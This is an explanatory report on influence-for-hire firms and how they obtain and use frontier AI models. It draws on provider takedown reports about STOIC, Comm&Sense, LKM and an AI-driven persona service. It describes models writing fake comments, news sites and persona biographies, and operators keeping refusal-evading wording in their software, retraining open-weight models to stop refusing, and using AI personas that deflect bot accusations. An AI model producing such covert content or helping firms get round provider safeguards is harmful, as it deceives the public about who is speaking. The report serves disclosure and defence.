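# Influence-for-hire firms and their use of frontier AI models

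## What influence-for-hire firms sell and how they get AI models

An influence operation is an attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Influence-for-hire firms are private companies that run these operations for clients or sell clients the tools to run their own. Journalists and researchers also call the trade "disinformation for hire" or "disinformation as a service", though the content can be true. A true story posted by a thousand fake personas still deceives readers about who is speaking.

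Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines an influence-for-hire firm in much the same way, as one that sells deceptive campaigns, generally using fake accounts and fictitious identities (openparliament.ca, 2024). In October 2024, a Meta representative told Canadian parliamentarians that such firms, including Western ones, were on the rise worldwide (openparliament.ca, 2024). Meta had found dozens of them since 2017.

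The trade is older than ChatGPT. Most of what firms now do with AI models they did before with cheap labour and simpler software.

### What clients buy, and why

Many influence-for-hire firms are ordinary-looking marketing and public relations companies. Their typical clients are governments, politicians and businesses, according to *Commercial Disinformation* (Thomas and Reyes, 2023), a guide for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Campaigns tend to concern elections, proposed laws and other political fights, and a firm will promote or attack whatever the client chooses.

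The basic product is the fake account, or avatar, which has a name, a photograph (often stolen) and a posting history. An operator uses it to post praise, harass people or flood a hashtag. Firms also build fake news outlets, which make the client's message look like news and give the avatars something to link to. They also plant articles in real outlets, and some firms try to get real people who already have an audience to spread the message. Deccan Herald's *Disinformation for hire, a shadow industry, is quietly booming*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times report, describes how an agency named Fazze offered influencers work disparaging the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. Fazze claimed a London address where no such company seemed to exist. Some recipients made the offer public, but influencers in Brazil and India followed Fazze's script in videos posted to hundreds of thousands of viewers.

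Firms also sell dossiers of damaging material on a client's rivals. Lawful campaigns commission these too. The more aggressive firms hack rivals' email and read, leak or alter what they find.

Clients hire outside firms partly so they can deny involvement. If someone traces fake accounts to a contractor, the government that hired it can say it knew nothing. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project for tracking Russian disinformation, describes plausible deniability as a main attraction for states. Firms also regularly pass work to each other for deniability and legal cover, according to Emma Briant, a researcher on information warfare interviewed by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

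Clients also buy skills they lack. According to Axios' *Disinformation as a service crosses borders with ease* (2019), vendors in countries such as Russia and the Philippines had the language, local contacts and cultural background to sway an English-language conversation half a world away. A small campaign could be easy to buy. For *The Price of Influence*, the security company Recorded Future invented a business, then hired one vendor to promote it and another to attack it, both from Russian-speaking underground forums. The vendors did not know the business was fictitious, and one of the researchers called the process "quite easy".

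Clients may not get the influence they pay for. Thomas and Reyes point out that contracts often reward the number of posts, websites, followers or interactions, so a firm can fulfil its contract without changing anyone's mind. Such contracts give firms good reason to want an AI model that writes posts cheaply, even if nobody reads them.

### Team Jorge

The most detailed account of how a firm pitches its services comes from an undercover investigation that Forbidden Stories, a consortium of journalists, published in February 2023. Three reporters, from Radio France, Haaretz and TheMarker, posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. A chain of former intelligence officers and consultants led them to a man who called himself Jorge. Between July and December 2022, they met his group three times online and once at its office in Modi'in, Israel (Andrzejewski 2023,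 *Team Jorge*). The consortium identified Jorge as Tal Hanan, a former explosives specialist in the Israeli special forces and chief executive of a security company, Demoman International. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

Hanan gave the reporters live demonstrations that they could check. On one call he opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, a strategist for William Ruto, who won Kenya's presidency weeks later. Hanan sent one of Itumbi's contacts a message reading only "11", then tried to remove the evidence but deleted the message only from Itumbi's side. *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's account of the same investigation, describes how reporters found the recipient and confirmed that the message had arrived. Hanan also showed the Gmail account of Mozambique's agriculture minister, who told reporters that the address and contents appeared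 to be his. Hanan said his team intercepted the codes that unlock an account by exploiting SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to route calls and texts.

The group's main product was Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS), a program that controlled more than 30,000 avatars. Each avatar had accounts on several services, and some had working Amazon profiles. Platforms require a phone number to keep such accounts out, but websites sell one-off text verification for 50 cents or less. The program also sent its traffic through household internet connections so that it looked local. To test it, the reporters asked the group to make a hashtag trend about the death of Emmanuel, an internet-famous emu who was still alive, and the avatars spread #RIP_Emmanuel. By following those accounts, the consortium found more than 1,700 Twitter profiles that OCCRP connects to 21 campaigns. It often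 could not identify the clients.

AIMS could already generate tweets from an operator's keywords and choice of a positive, negative or neutral tone. In Andrzejewski's account, it produced ten tweets attacking Chad's government in twelve seconds. The English was poor (one tweet deplored the "incompetence and nepotism of president of Chad brother Déby"), and neither account names the model used. An associate boasted that one operator could run 300 profiles.

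Hanan also claimed he could place stories on French television, and played a clip from the news channel BFM TV about sanctions on Russia hurting yacht builders in Monaco. When the consortium showed the clip to the channel, its managers suspended the presenter and opened an audit. The presenter said he had followed a lobbyist's instructions and suggested he might have been tricked. Both men denied that any payment passed between them. The lobbyist would not name his client, and said such deals run through intermediaries who do not know the final client either.

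Much of what else the group claims is sales talk. Nobody has confirmed that it ran 33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of them successful, or that it had a staff of about 100. Andrzejewski found no definitive proof that the group was behind attempts to manipulate the Kenyan election, although the evidence of the break-in to Itumbi's account is solid.

Hanan told the reporters that a presidential campaign usually cost €15 million, and that he would take this one, with two months to go, for at least €6 million. In 2015 he had sent Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy later notorious for harvesting Facebook data, a brochure quoting $160,000 plus $40,000 in travel. That quote covered only eight weeks of research and preparation, so comparing the two does not show how far prices rose. Both were asking prices. The reporters never signed a contract, and no published record shows what a client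 paid.

### How large the market was

In May 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events, and said it had traced some of the activity to Archimedes Group, another Israeli company. The network mainly targeted African countries, including Nigeria, Senegal and Tunisia. Gleicher (2019) reported in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* that about 2.8 million accounts followed the network's pages and that it spent $812,000 on advertising between 2012 and 2019. Facebook banned Archimedes and all its subsidiaries.

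The company's website promised to "change reality" to suit the client, according to CKPGToday's *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections*. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group of online investigators to whom Facebook gave part of the list in advance, found pages posing as news outlets, leak sites and even fact-checkers. One page claimed to be run by communication students in Mali who were exposing fake news there, but its managers were in Senegal and Portugal. A reader pointed out that a patriotic page for Niger showed a mosque in Casablanca. The lab counted at least 13 target countries and saw no common ideology, so it concluded in *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World* that the motive was profit. It could not tell how well the network had worked, because the accounts that liked the posts might have been fake too. Neither Facebook nor the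 lab named a client.

*Industrialized Disinformation*, from the Oxford Internet Institute (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021), is the source most people cite for the market as a whole. It found private firms running manipulation campaigns for political actors in 48 countries in 2020, up from nine in 2017. It also counted more than 65 firms since 2018 and almost $60 million in contracts since 2009.

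These numbers are uncertain. The team built its inventory mainly from news reports, then checked them against other literature and with experts, so it probably misses firms that no journalist had exposed. For many countries, the researchers relied on English-language coverage. They counted only work for governments and parties, not for corporate clients. The number of countries with firms nearly doubled in the last year, from 25 to 48, while platforms were publishing many more takedowns, and the data can't show whether the trade grew or detection improved. The unit is also inconsistent, with 48 countries in the report but 48 "instances" of private companies at work in the web summary by Bradshaw and colleagues. The report mostly dates the $60 million to the years since 2009, but one passage apparently dates it to 2019 and 2020 alone.

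The Oxford team suspects the true spending is much higher. Hanan's prices suggest the same, unless he was exaggerating wildly. One presidential campaign at €15 million would equal about a quarter of all the spending the team could confirm over more than a decade.

Newer figures exist, but none of them replaces Oxford's count:

- Global Voices' *Private firms profiting from your vote* (2023) gives a total of over 500 companies worldwide, but this takes in political consultants, data brokers and software suppliers, many of them doing lawful campaign work.
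- The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial tally of Meta's takedowns with no named author, lists 214 operations from 2018 to 2025 and 182 entities behind them. The entities include armies, parties and media companies as well as agencies, and the site gives the number of origin countries as 58 in one place and 70 in another.
- Gouliev (2026), in *Disinformation-as-a-Service*, surveyed more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web that sell engagement, amplification and targeting. That shows a busy retail trade, and puts no total value on it.

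Before AI models arrived, there were at least dozens of influence-for-hire firms, in dozens of countries. Any precise figure for the size of the market, then or now, is a guess.

### Public relations on one side, the state on the other

Influence-for-hire and lawful public relations both involve paying someone to persuade the public, often without the public noticing, but influence-for-hire deceives people about who is speaking or who is paying. The distinction is usually clear for a single campaign but often unclear for a company, because the same company may do both. Thomas and Reyes describe InsightID, a Jakarta marketing firm that ran advertising for clients in the K-pop business and that investigators tied to a covert campaign whitewashing the Indonesian government's conduct in West Papua. Meta reported in 2023 that Predictvia, a company registered in Florida that advertised itself as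 fighting misinformation, had run dozens of fake accounts, along with fake websites, aimed at politics in Guatemala and Honduras.

Paid influencers make the line even harder to draw, since they are real people who may believe what they post. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, describe an opaque, multimillion-dollar business behind content that looks grassroots to voters. In one example, California's campaign regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor and closed the case without fines. In another, bot accounts in India posted street interviews with Michigan voters for a fee, which is much closer to what Archimedes did.

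Influence-for-hire firms are also hard to separate from the state. An intelligence service or army unit that runs fake accounts with its own staff falls outside the trade. But in China, for-profit companies that monitor and manage public opinion form a large market with close ties to the party-state, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026). One of them, GoLaxy, has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leaked documents show it working on AI-enabled campaigns aimed at Western social media. *The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov, 2025) describes a Russian market for political warfare, in which the best-known contractor is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US sanctions. Sometimes the state is just a customer. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) discusses a marketing firm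 that, while working for the Israeli government, invented an American think tank and published over 100 reports under its name in little more than a week. A firm can also teach officials to run influence operations themselves. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) reports that the Israeli company BlackCore did this for government employees in Angola.

### Five ways to get a model

A firm that wants to replace Team Jorge's clumsy text generator can now use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. It can get one in five ways, which differ mainly in how much of the firm's use the provider, the company that offers access to the model, can see.

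The simplest way for a firm to get an AI model is through a consumer subscription to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The provider then holds the user's email address, payment details, IP address, device information and conversations. The conversations can be very revealing, because people explain to a chatbot what they are trying to do. An employee may paste in a client's brief, ask for twenty comments in the voices of different local residents, and later ask for help with a progress report. The identifying details are weaker evidence, because a virtual private network (VPN) disguises the user's location and the payment card may belong to someone else.

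An API account lets the firm's own software send requests to the model automatically, which is how a firm would build a model into a product like AIMS. The provider sees the account holder, the billing, the volume of requests and the text going in and out, including any standing instructions the firm has written for the model. It does not see the interface clients use or where the output ends up, and requests from different clients may all arrive under the firm's name. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no text after answering. Automated filters can still check each request as it passes, but investigators have little text to review later.

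Cloud platforms are a third way to get models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out models, including ones developed by other companies, alongside storage and computing power. The customer's contract is with the cloud company, which knows who pays the bill and may run its own checks for abuse. The model's developer may learn little more than how much the platform's customers use the model in total. If the developer bans a firm from its own service, the cloud company may not find out.

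Resellers buy access to AI models and sell it to others. Many are legitimate, such as apps that offer several models under one subscription. Others sell cheap or anonymous accounts, often in countries where the model provider does not operate. The provider's customer is the reseller, so the provider cannot tell individual users apart unless the reseller attaches an identifier to each user's requests. The provider can cut off the reseller, but doing so also cuts off the reseller's innocent users.

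Finally, a firm can download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has released, and run it on its own or rented machines. The developer then can't see how the firm uses the model and has no account to close, and the firm can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The firm does need hardware and someone who can run the model. It can pay a hosting company to provide both, but then the host can see its requests.

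Most published cases of influence firms using AI come from the providers' own investigations, which cover consumer subscriptions and direct API accounts best. Firms that downloaded a model, or bought access through a careful reseller, will be missing from the public record however common they are.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the Breakout Scale to judge whether an operation they found mattered. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published the scale in 2020 while he was at the network-analysis company Graphika. Researchers who uncover an operation rarely know what it was meant to achieve, so *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories based on things an outsider can observe: how many platforms and communities the content reaches, and who picks it up.

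1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either to several communities on one platform or across several platforms within one community.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

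A "community" here is a group of people who already share an interest or outlook. A hundred avatars on X that only follow and repost each other are in Category One, however much they publish. The yacht story that Hanan showed off would count as Category Four because of one midnight broadcast. Category Six is an odd mixture, since a call for violence qualifies an operation even if hardly anyone saw it.

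The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads and treats that spread as a guide to its probable impact. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to assess an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. Outsiders can therefore use it quickly, but a high score does not establish that anyone changed their mind. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that the only rigorous test is to compare the targets' behaviour with what would probably have happened without the operation. That is right in principle, but almost nobody has such a comparison for a covert campaign, especially in the days after its discovery, when a provider has to decide what to publish.

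A low score can also mislead. Some operations never seek a wide audience, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a recent critique of the scale, gives the example of a commercial service that Anthropic caught using Claude to run fake personas for clients. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that operations like this, which build relationships inside a community over time, called for new measures alongside the Breakout Scale. Team Jorge's hacking is similarly hard to score. The group claimed to have sent false messages from hacked accounts to ministers and military commanders. Such a message has one reader, and it would register on the scale only if it led to some visible action, which would put it straight into Category Six.

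## Marketing firms that used ChatGPT and Claude to write covert content

OpenAI and Anthropic have caught several marketing and campaign firms using ChatGPT or Claude, as ordinary customers, to write covert content. An influence-for-hire firm may already have a client, fake accounts and somewhere to publish, but it still needs text. These firms used the models to write comments, articles and invented biographies, and did the rest of the work with methods similar to Team Jorge's.

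### STOIC

The earliest well-documented case is STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes a cluster of accounts that STOIC used to write content for X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and a few websites. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings in May 2024. The operation's name refers to Zeno, the founder of Stoic philosophy, and to the posts' lack of engagement.

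STOIC's staff asked the models for web articles and social media comments. They also specified the age, gender and location of fictional people, and the models produced personas with short biographies for social media profiles. When the staff asked for research on people in Israel who had commented publicly about the Histadrut, the country's trade union federation, the models refused to supply personal information. OpenAI mentions no other refusal in the case.

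The network ran separate campaigns. Some posts criticised UNRWA, the UN relief agency for Palestinians. Others warned Canadians about "radical Islamists", accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, or described Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. A Hebrew campaign praised the Histadrut and its leaders. In May 2024 the network began attacking India's ruling BJP and praising the opposition Congress party. OpenAI cut off some of the Indian activity less than 24 hours after it began. It also saw signs that STOIC was preparing a campaign for Ghana. Four websites posed as activist groups concerned with Gaza and with relations between Jews and Muslims.

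OpenAI does not say who hired STOIC. The topics suggest more than one client, since the same customer probably wouldn't pay both to flatter an Israeli union's leadership and to help the Indian opposition. But STOIC used the same fake accounts for different campaigns. In the first four days of May, one X account posted something to establish its persona, then a comment about Canada, then one about India. Reusing accounts saves money, but it also lets an investigator who finds one campaign trace the accounts to others.

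STOIC's work was poor in other ways. Many of the profile pictures came from an older kind of image generator whose faces anyone can download for free, yet STOIC used the same face on several accounts. Sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post. The network also replied to famous people about subjects they had not raised. Under a post by the television host Laura Ingraham about Donald Trump's taste in music, one account complained that Qatar was "buying up" America.

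The network's posts attracted little attention. Most of the replies came from its own accounts, and a YouTube channel for the Canadian campaign had one video with no views. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which covers content that appears on several platforms but gets little amplification from outside the network. Actual engagement may have been somewhat higher, because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts when OpenAI looked.

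OpenAI does not explain what first drew its attention to STOIC, but outside researchers had publicly described the network in February 2024, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab published more in March. When platforms disabled the accounts that the lab had found, STOIC acquired new ones. Meta and OpenAI announced their actions against the firm within a day of each other, according to NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company".

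### Comm&Sense

Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in Makati in the Philippines, concentrated on domestic politics, whereas STOIC covered half a dozen topics. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) ties Comm&Sense to ChatGPT accounts that produced comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, sometimes calling her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the ogre princess in the *Shrek* films.

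The user first gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies. The user then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words each. Finally, ChatGPT wrote pitches and statistical analyses presenting the campaign as a product. OpenAI thinks these were for the firm's existing client and any future ones.

According to the pitches, the operation had created five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda, and OpenAI found them. All five had started posting in mid-February 2025 and carried the same videos under different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then posted the ChatGPT comments under the videos. On Facebook, fake accounts commented on news reports by real outlets such as ABS-CBN, which had no apparent connection to the campaign. Pascual reports in *OpenAI bans PH users tied to AI-generated pro-Marcos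 campaign* that the Facebook profiles had no friends and dated only from around December 2024.

The operation posted at least thousands of comments. Of those OpenAI found, most had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more. OpenAI again placed the operation in Category Two. But the user wrote in the prompts that the Facebook comments were meant to inundate the comment sections, and likes are a poor measure of that. A reader may scroll past a long run of comments praising the president without clicking on anything and still come away thinking he is popular. OpenAI judged that the flooding worked partially at best.

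Pascual reports that Comm&Sense's sales pitches claimed high reach and engagement and exaggerated how well the campaign had worked. The firm used ChatGPT both to produce the comments and to persuade potential clients to buy them. If its contracts rewarded the number of posts, as Thomas and Reyes found contracts often do, the pitches may have mattered more to its income than the comments.

The buyer of the comments is unknown. OpenAI refers only to a "presumed current client". Marcos benefited from the comments, but a party, an ally or a businessman could have paid for them without asking him. Comm&Sense had not responded to the Inquirer when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*, and Pascual got no statement from the company either. OpenAI does not disclose how it found the accounts, but it believes, based on technical and behavioural signs, that the same user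 tried several times to regain access after the ban.

### The campaign for Konstantin Rudnev

In the STOIC and Comm&Sense cases, the firm seems to have run the whole campaign. A campaign about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentina arrested in 2025, gives a rare view of a contractor taking orders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and further activity that probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI links the Pakistani part to an unnamed "for-hire actor". The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly wrote in Russian.

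The user in Pakistan once asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions that someone had sent. They required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the contractor to send daily progress updates. Separately, a Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. These covered the number of posts expected per day and ways to make the fake accounts convincing. OpenAI does not say how many accounts there were, but at 20 posts a day each, even 50 accounts would need a thousand posts daily, which would give a contractor reason to automate the writing.

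The operation began by setting up its own outlets, a group of Facebook Pages registered on October 14 and 15, 2025, that posed as Argentine news organisations. ChatGPT wrote general news items of three or four paragraphs, which made the Pages look like working newsrooms. Among these items the operation placed articles about the Rudnev case that ChatGPT had translated from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. It also published on YouTube and Medium, and got a few articles onto real Argentine news websites. It then used other ChatGPT accounts in its network to generate comments on the articles. At least one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em dashes, presumably because readers associate them with AI.

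OpenAI named the operation "Trolling Stone" because one of its targets was Rolling Stone's Argentine edition, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru" in June. The network responded by commenting on the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music with complaints about its journalism. Some complaints cited an article that supposedly refuted the magazine. The article was published under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited it with ChatGPT the day before.

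OpenAI does not identify the client who paid the contractor in Pakistan, and the evidence does not establish who it was. The content praised Rudnev, denied any wrongdoing and attacked the Argentine legal system, which suggests the client wanted him cleared. Some of the Russian-language accounts also asked for promotional material for women's groups, with references to yoga, meditation and shamanism. Press reports describe such activities as recruitment tactics for Rudnev's alleged cult, though OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were.

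The Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions, no better than STOIC's campaign. OpenAI still rated the campaign at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, two steps above STOIC's, because regional news outlets in Argentina had apparently published some of the articles. OpenAI could not tell how the articles got there. An editor may have accepted them in good faith or for money, but the rating would be the same either way.

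As with Comm&Sense, the published account leaves out how OpenAI detected the activity. Readers could have found a strong hint of it in Facebook's transparency settings, which listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan for El Horizonte, a Page that claimed an editorial address in Argentina.

### LKM Company

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest operation of this kind that either provider has described in detail to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. While STOIC and Comm&Sense mainly posted comments, LKM built roughly 70 fake news websites for audiences on six continents and used Claude to write their content.

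The operation set up the websites first, registering their domains from France within about ten weeks in mid-2025. It gave each site a matching account on X and created more than 250 other X accounts to comment on and share the articles. Most of those accounts were created in June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photographs. All the sites ran on the same hosting set-up, though they looked independent of one another.

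Claude then wrote the articles. Every prompt specified output in JSON, a structured format that software can read, with the text already laid out as a web page. The prompts also set exact character limits and required three or four links to other pages on the same site. With these instructions, a program can send a source article to the model, receive a finished page and publish it automatically. Anthropic believes the links and format served to raise the sites' search rankings.

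Some of the articles were original. Many others began as real reporting by legitimate journalists, which Claude rewrote with a political slant for a particular country. Anthropic found three recurring methods:

- The network rewrote one source story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. A report on a new immigration rule, say, could become an alarm on one site and a welcome on another.
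- It added a political angle to stories that had none.
- It moved stories from one country to an unrelated region and dropped the context that would have let readers understand them.

The articles carried the names of invented journalists, which made each site seem to have a staff. By the time of Anthropic's report, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of about 127 per site. It mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

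The Congolese material exposed the network. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The tone varied to suit each region, and X accounts circulated the links at the same time. Unconnected newsrooms sometimes run the same agency story within minutes, but they do not usually share a hosting set-up and a group of commenters who all joined X in the same two months, as these sites did. Anthropic, which was already investigating influence operations in the region, used a shared hosting identifier to connect the 70 or so sites to a single operator's account. It banned the account and the organisation behind it. There is more published evidence connecting the sites to each other than to LKM.

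Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before the network could build a real audience. Most of the articles did draw little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale. But the ban did not come especially early in the network's life. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the account apparently stayed open for at least eleven weeks after the burst of September 11, and the network published thousands of articles before the ban. The Breakout Scale also does not measure search rankings. If LKM wanted people searching for a Congolese minister to find a friendly article, a lack of followers on X would not show that it had failed.

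The client is again unknown. Anthropic says the network changed its politics according to who was paying, but also says it could not confirm which customers commissioned the content. It therefore inferred the payments from the sites' contradictory politics. That inference is reasonable, but an advertising agency might also write for both sides to attract clicks, or to build up established-looking sites that it could rent out later.

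The strongest evidence of a paying client is in the Congolese case. The 318 articles about the DRC generally sided with its government on Rwanda and on regional mineral deals. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had ties to the DRC, and the Congolese news page became the most popular account in the operation. An X account calling itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the other accounts. Anthropic concludes that one or more customers with a stake in the conflict may have been involved, and reports no evidence that any government directed the work. But the 318 articles are less than 4% of the total, so LKM either wrote the rest for other clients or published mostly padding.

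PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a reprint of a Radio France Internationale story, also describes the clients as unidentified. LKM does not appear to have responded publicly to the accusation.

### Advertising and propaganda from the same desk

Some of these customers used the same accounts for ordinary marketing. A minority of what ChatGPT wrote for Comm&Sense was commercial marketing copy, which OpenAI took as a sign that the customer was a public relations firm with several clients. OpenAI (2025) found a similar mix in an operation called Stop News, which promoted Russian companies and unlicensed gambling sites alongside its covert political content.

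In a Kenyan case, Anthropic banned an account whose user had Claude write tweets for both political and commercial astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The user asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. Under the marketing name "Elkins Marketer", the user used the same template, word for word, for Kenyan shops and brands. Claude turned one promotional message into a set of supposedly spontaneous tweets, with a link in every fifth one.

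OpenAI had tipped off Anthropic after a user OpenAI had banned returned to its service. Anthropic never learned who the user was. It thinks the work was plausibly in line with the ruling coalition, but it did not establish who ordered it and found no sign of government involvement. The tweets stayed within a circle of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, which put them in Category One.

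Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that advertising or marketing firms ran two of the nine influence operations it describes alongside their ordinary commercial work. It does not specify which two. LKM and the Kenyan marketer are the most likely, because the other commercial case concerns BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to an election-manipulation platform.

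OpenAI reports no ordinary advertising in STOIC's accounts or in the Rudnev campaign, and Anthropic does not describe any in LKM's use of Claude. Firms that do mix ordinary advertising with covert content are harder for a provider to judge. An agency that also writes shampoo adverts has a real business, real invoices and a good reason to need large amounts of short, chatty text, so its line of work would not look odd.

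### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Many of these firms' requests also resembled ordinary ones. Novelists need invented people with an age and a home town. Publishers ask for a news story in another language, or a shorter version with links to related articles. A campaign volunteer might want a ten-word comment praising the president. The text usually became deceptive later, when a firm posted it under dozens of false names, a step that did not involve the model.

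OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a June 2026 case involving a cluster of ChatGPT users who were probably the social media team of an unnamed private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The users, who relied on VPNs because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, wanted to convince Americans that data centers were pushing up household electricity bills. They asked for comic strips, based on real reporting from a regional newspaper, about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Likely fake accounts on X then posted the images and comments with links to legitimate news stories.

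Many real Americans hold the same opinion about data centers and could have asked for the same comics. The staff also used ChatGPT for clerical work that no filter could sensibly block, such as extracting usernames from text, removing hyperlinks and arranging data for a spreadsheet. The models did refuse to write inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. As with STOIC's request for information about people who discussed the Histadrut, the models refused when the request targeted particular people. Requests about public affairs in general were much less likely to look suspicious.

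Other requests revealed that the work was covert. The Kenyan marketer explicitly told Claude to disguise a coordinated campaign. The contractor in Pakistan pasted in orders for running fake accounts, and Comm&Sense had ChatGPT write the sales pitch for its own covert operation. The Chinese team asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how to keep fake Facebook accounts running, with backup accounts and a "daily life" persona for each. The most incriminating text in these cases is often the office paperwork, because it shows the purpose of copy that looks innocent.

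According to Anthropic, LKM's requests were mostly fixed templates for producing web articles, much like those a lawful automated publisher might write. The articles' slant and invented bylines were grounds for suspicion, but the clearest signs Anthropic reports were on the open web, where dozens of supposedly separate newsrooms shared one host and ran the same story within three minutes.

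## Firms that built a model into a product for clients

LKM and the Kenyan marketer had Claude write text that they published themselves. Other firms have used a model to build a product they can sell repeatedly, such as a control panel for fake accounts or a system for targeting voters. Their clients can benefit from the model without dealing with the company that provides it.

### How a firm becomes a vector

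A model provider can check, question or ban only its customer, the person or company that holds the account. When an influence-for-hire firm builds a product on a model, the firm is the customer, and the client uses the firm's dashboard or deals with its sales staff. The firm therefore gives the model's abilities to clients the provider has never heard of.

A worker for a political party that pays for such a product might log in, choose an opponent and a tone, and ask for fifty comments. The firm's server would send the request to the model from the firm's own API account, so the model's provider could not tell that the party was behind it unless the text named the party.

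A reseller also stands between the provider and the final user, but it sells access to the model. An influence firm's client buys fake supporters or a profile of the voters in a marginal seat, and may not know or care which model the firm used.

Some clients need an intermediary because they could not build the product themselves. A provincial politician, for example, is unlikely to employ programmers or own a stock of well-aged fake accounts. Other clients have the staff but could not get an account with the model provider, perhaps because they are under sanctions or work in a country where the provider does not operate. Firms can also pass on skills, as BlackCore did when it trained officials in Angola, but the people they train still need access to a model.

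Once one employee finds wording that gets around a model's refusals, the firm can save it in its software, and every later client benefits. But if the provider bans the firm's account, it cuts off all of those clients from its model at once, including ones it could never have found separately.

### The persona service of 2025

Anthropic published its first case of this kind in April 2025. A commercial service that Anthropic did not name had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) describes the operation as financially motivated.

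The operators kept a structured record of each persona in JSON, the format that LKM later required for its articles. According to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, they tracked and updated each persona's attributes, its history of engagement with other accounts, and the themes it was promoting. A language model has no information from earlier conversations unless the software supplies it again. With the record included in a request, Claude could keep a persona's opinions and manner consistent over time and across both platforms.

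Claude also decided how the personas reacted to real people's posts. The software could prompt it to choose whether a given persona should like a post, share it, comment on it or leave it alone, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. If Claude chose a comment, it wrote one in the persona's voice and language. The operators instructed each persona to reply with humour or sarcasm when another user accused it of being a bot.

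This went well beyond Team Jorge's software, which wrote tweets after an operator had chosen the keywords and the tone. Here Claude also chose which posts to answer, the part of the job that needs some judgement about people. An operator who has to make each of those choices can manage only a limited number of conversations.

Anthropic identified at least four campaigns that used the same system, and inferred that the service had several clients. The campaigns supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. Some personas praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, while others promoted Kenyan politicians and development projects. It is hard to think of one client who would want all of that. The inference is firmer than the similar one about LKM, because LKM's websites might have earned money from clicks or from being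 rented out later, while a fake account that likes a post about Kenyan development earns nothing unless someone pays for it.

Anthropic named none of the clients. It thought the work resembled state-backed campaigns but could not tie it to any state.

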